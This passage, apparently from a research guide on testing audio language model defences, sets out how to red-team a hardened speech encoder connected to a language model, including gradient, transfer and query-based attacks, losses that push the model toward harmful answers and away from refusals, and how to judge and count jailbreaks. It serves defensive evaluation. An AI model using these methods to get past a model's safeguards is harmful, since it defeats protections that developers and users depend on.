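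7. *Include an attack that needs no gradients.* If it often succeeds on recordings where the gradient attack fails, the model is probably masking its gradients. Carlini and colleagues note that such attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per input, so a failure after a few hundred queries means little.

8. *Try perturbations outside the training limit, and report them separately.* They show users what a claim about small waveform changes leaves out. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) includes tests of its attack on both the temporal-dependency detector and an adversarially trained model. Vocoder attacks and changes to a neural codec's latent representation are newer options. Developers who train on these perturbations can no longer use them to measure general robustness.

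9. *Have people transcribe the adversarial audio.* If listeners can't understand the words either, the model's error is not evidence of a weakness.

10. *Give the sample size, an interval and the judge's error rates.* About 400 recordings are enough to measure a rate to within five percentage points. People should check the judge separately for each defence, since its errors may differ between models.

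11. *Release the weights and the code.* When Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. The released model should be the one in the published tests, with a simple command that runs the full defence. Where public release would be dangerous, as Peri and colleagues feared, developers could give outside testers private access.

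Developers should also report performance on ordinary speech, including how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### Testing a hardened encoder inside a language model

Suppose a company adversarially trains a Whisper-type encoder and connects it to a language model. The company claims that the system will not answer harmful questions even if an attacker has all the weights, provided the perturbation stays at least 30 dB below the speech. The system makes no random choices. An outside tester has recordings of 400 different harmful questions, none of them used in training, and 400 harmless ones.

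In the table, a pass is one run of the model, including the backward run when the attack needs a gradient. The settings are illustrative.

| Stage | Test | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean speech and random noise, on the hardened, ordinarily fine-tuned and original versions | 4,800 |
| 2 | Numerical gradient check, then PGD on the original version (50 questions, 100 steps) | 7,000 |
| 3 | Attack on the encoder alone (400 questions, two losses, 200 steps) | 160,000 |
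| 4 | Tuning of the full attack (50 questions, four step sizes, 1,000 steps) | 200,000 |
| 5 | Full attack through the whole system (400 questions, three losses, five starts, 500 steps) | 400,000 to 3,000,000 |
| 6 | Transfer from a second hardened model trained with another random seed (400 questions, 500 steps) | 200,000 |
| 7 | Search without gradients (50 questions, 10,000 queries) | 500,000 |
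| 8 | Four other noise limits (50 questions, 500 steps) | 100,000 |
| 9 | Vocoder attack, Kenansville and 20 different readings of each question | 36,000 |

The less demanding stages come first because their results can invalidate the more demanding ones. Stage 1 measures how often each version answers harmful questions without any attack, and how much of any improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning. If PGD fails on the original version in stage 2, the tester should fix the attack before continuing.

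Stage 3 shows whether the training hardened the encoder itself. The tester should play the resulting recordings to the whole system and also use them as extra starting points in stage 5. In stage 4, each 1,000-step run also provides results for every smaller number of steps, so plotting the curve requires no extra runs. The tester can tune the attack on questions from the main 400, because fitting the attack to them only makes the test harder.

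Of the three losses in stage 5, one could favour an agreeing opening, another could favour the original model's harmful answer to the same question, and the third could make common refusals less likely. The tester can drop a question once an attack on it succeeds. The stage then takes about 400,000 passes if every run succeeds on half of the remaining questions, and three million if no attack succeeds.

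Stages 6 and 7 check stage 5. If either succeeds on many questions where the full attack failed, the tester should restart the gradient attack from the recordings that succeeded. Stage 8 checks that the attack succeeds more often as the limit rises. Stage 9 belongs in a separate column of the results, because its attacks are not held to the 30 dB limit.

The total is between 1.6 and 4.2 million passes. At 0.2 seconds each, that is roughly four to ten days on one graphics card. Training the second model and writing out full replies for the judge would add to that time.

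With a random defence and 50 draws per step, even the lower figure for stage 5 rises to 20 million passes, or about 46 days. The tester could attack 50 questions instead of 400, which would take about six days but widen the margin of error to about 14 percentage points. That is better than using one draw per step on all 400, because readers would see the wider margin of error but couldn't tell that the attack was weak.

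### Is a jailbreak too vague to measure?

These standards grew out of image classification, where a program can check whether the label is wrong. But whether a language model's reply is harmful depends on a policy and on how specific and accurate the reply is, so critics could argue that a stronger attack may only find more mistakes by the judge.

Nasr and colleagues saw this happen. In one test, their attacking model had to make the target produce a certain phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times in its own text, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This raised the score without giving any evidence about the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

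More attempts also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies, a question tried in all 15 runs of stage 5 has about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A tester who stops at the first flagged reply would count that false alarm as a success. People should therefore confirm each success before the tester drops the question. The judge that scores the final results should also differ from any judge that guides the attack.

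Testers can check whether some attacks succeeded without judging whether the output is harmful. Ziv et al. and Roh et al., for example, looked for exact commands and sentences. If an audio model can use other software, a tester can check whether it sent an email or deleted a file. These tests make defences easier to compare, but they measure whether an attacker can control the model, not whether it will give dangerous advice.

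Speech recognition has a similar problem, because word error rate counts a harmless misspelling and a missing "not" as one error each. Tramèr and colleagues used a targeted attack on the temporal-dependency detector because untargeted attacks on speech typically just cause misspellings. Testers of speech recognisers still get useful results by stating what they count and publishing examples.

The difficulty of scoring replies matters most when two defences have similar results. It matters less for showing that a defence can be broken, because one harmful reply confirmed by people is enough. Scoring errors could explain ALMGuard's collapse only if the judge had wrongly flagged most of the safe replies as harmful.
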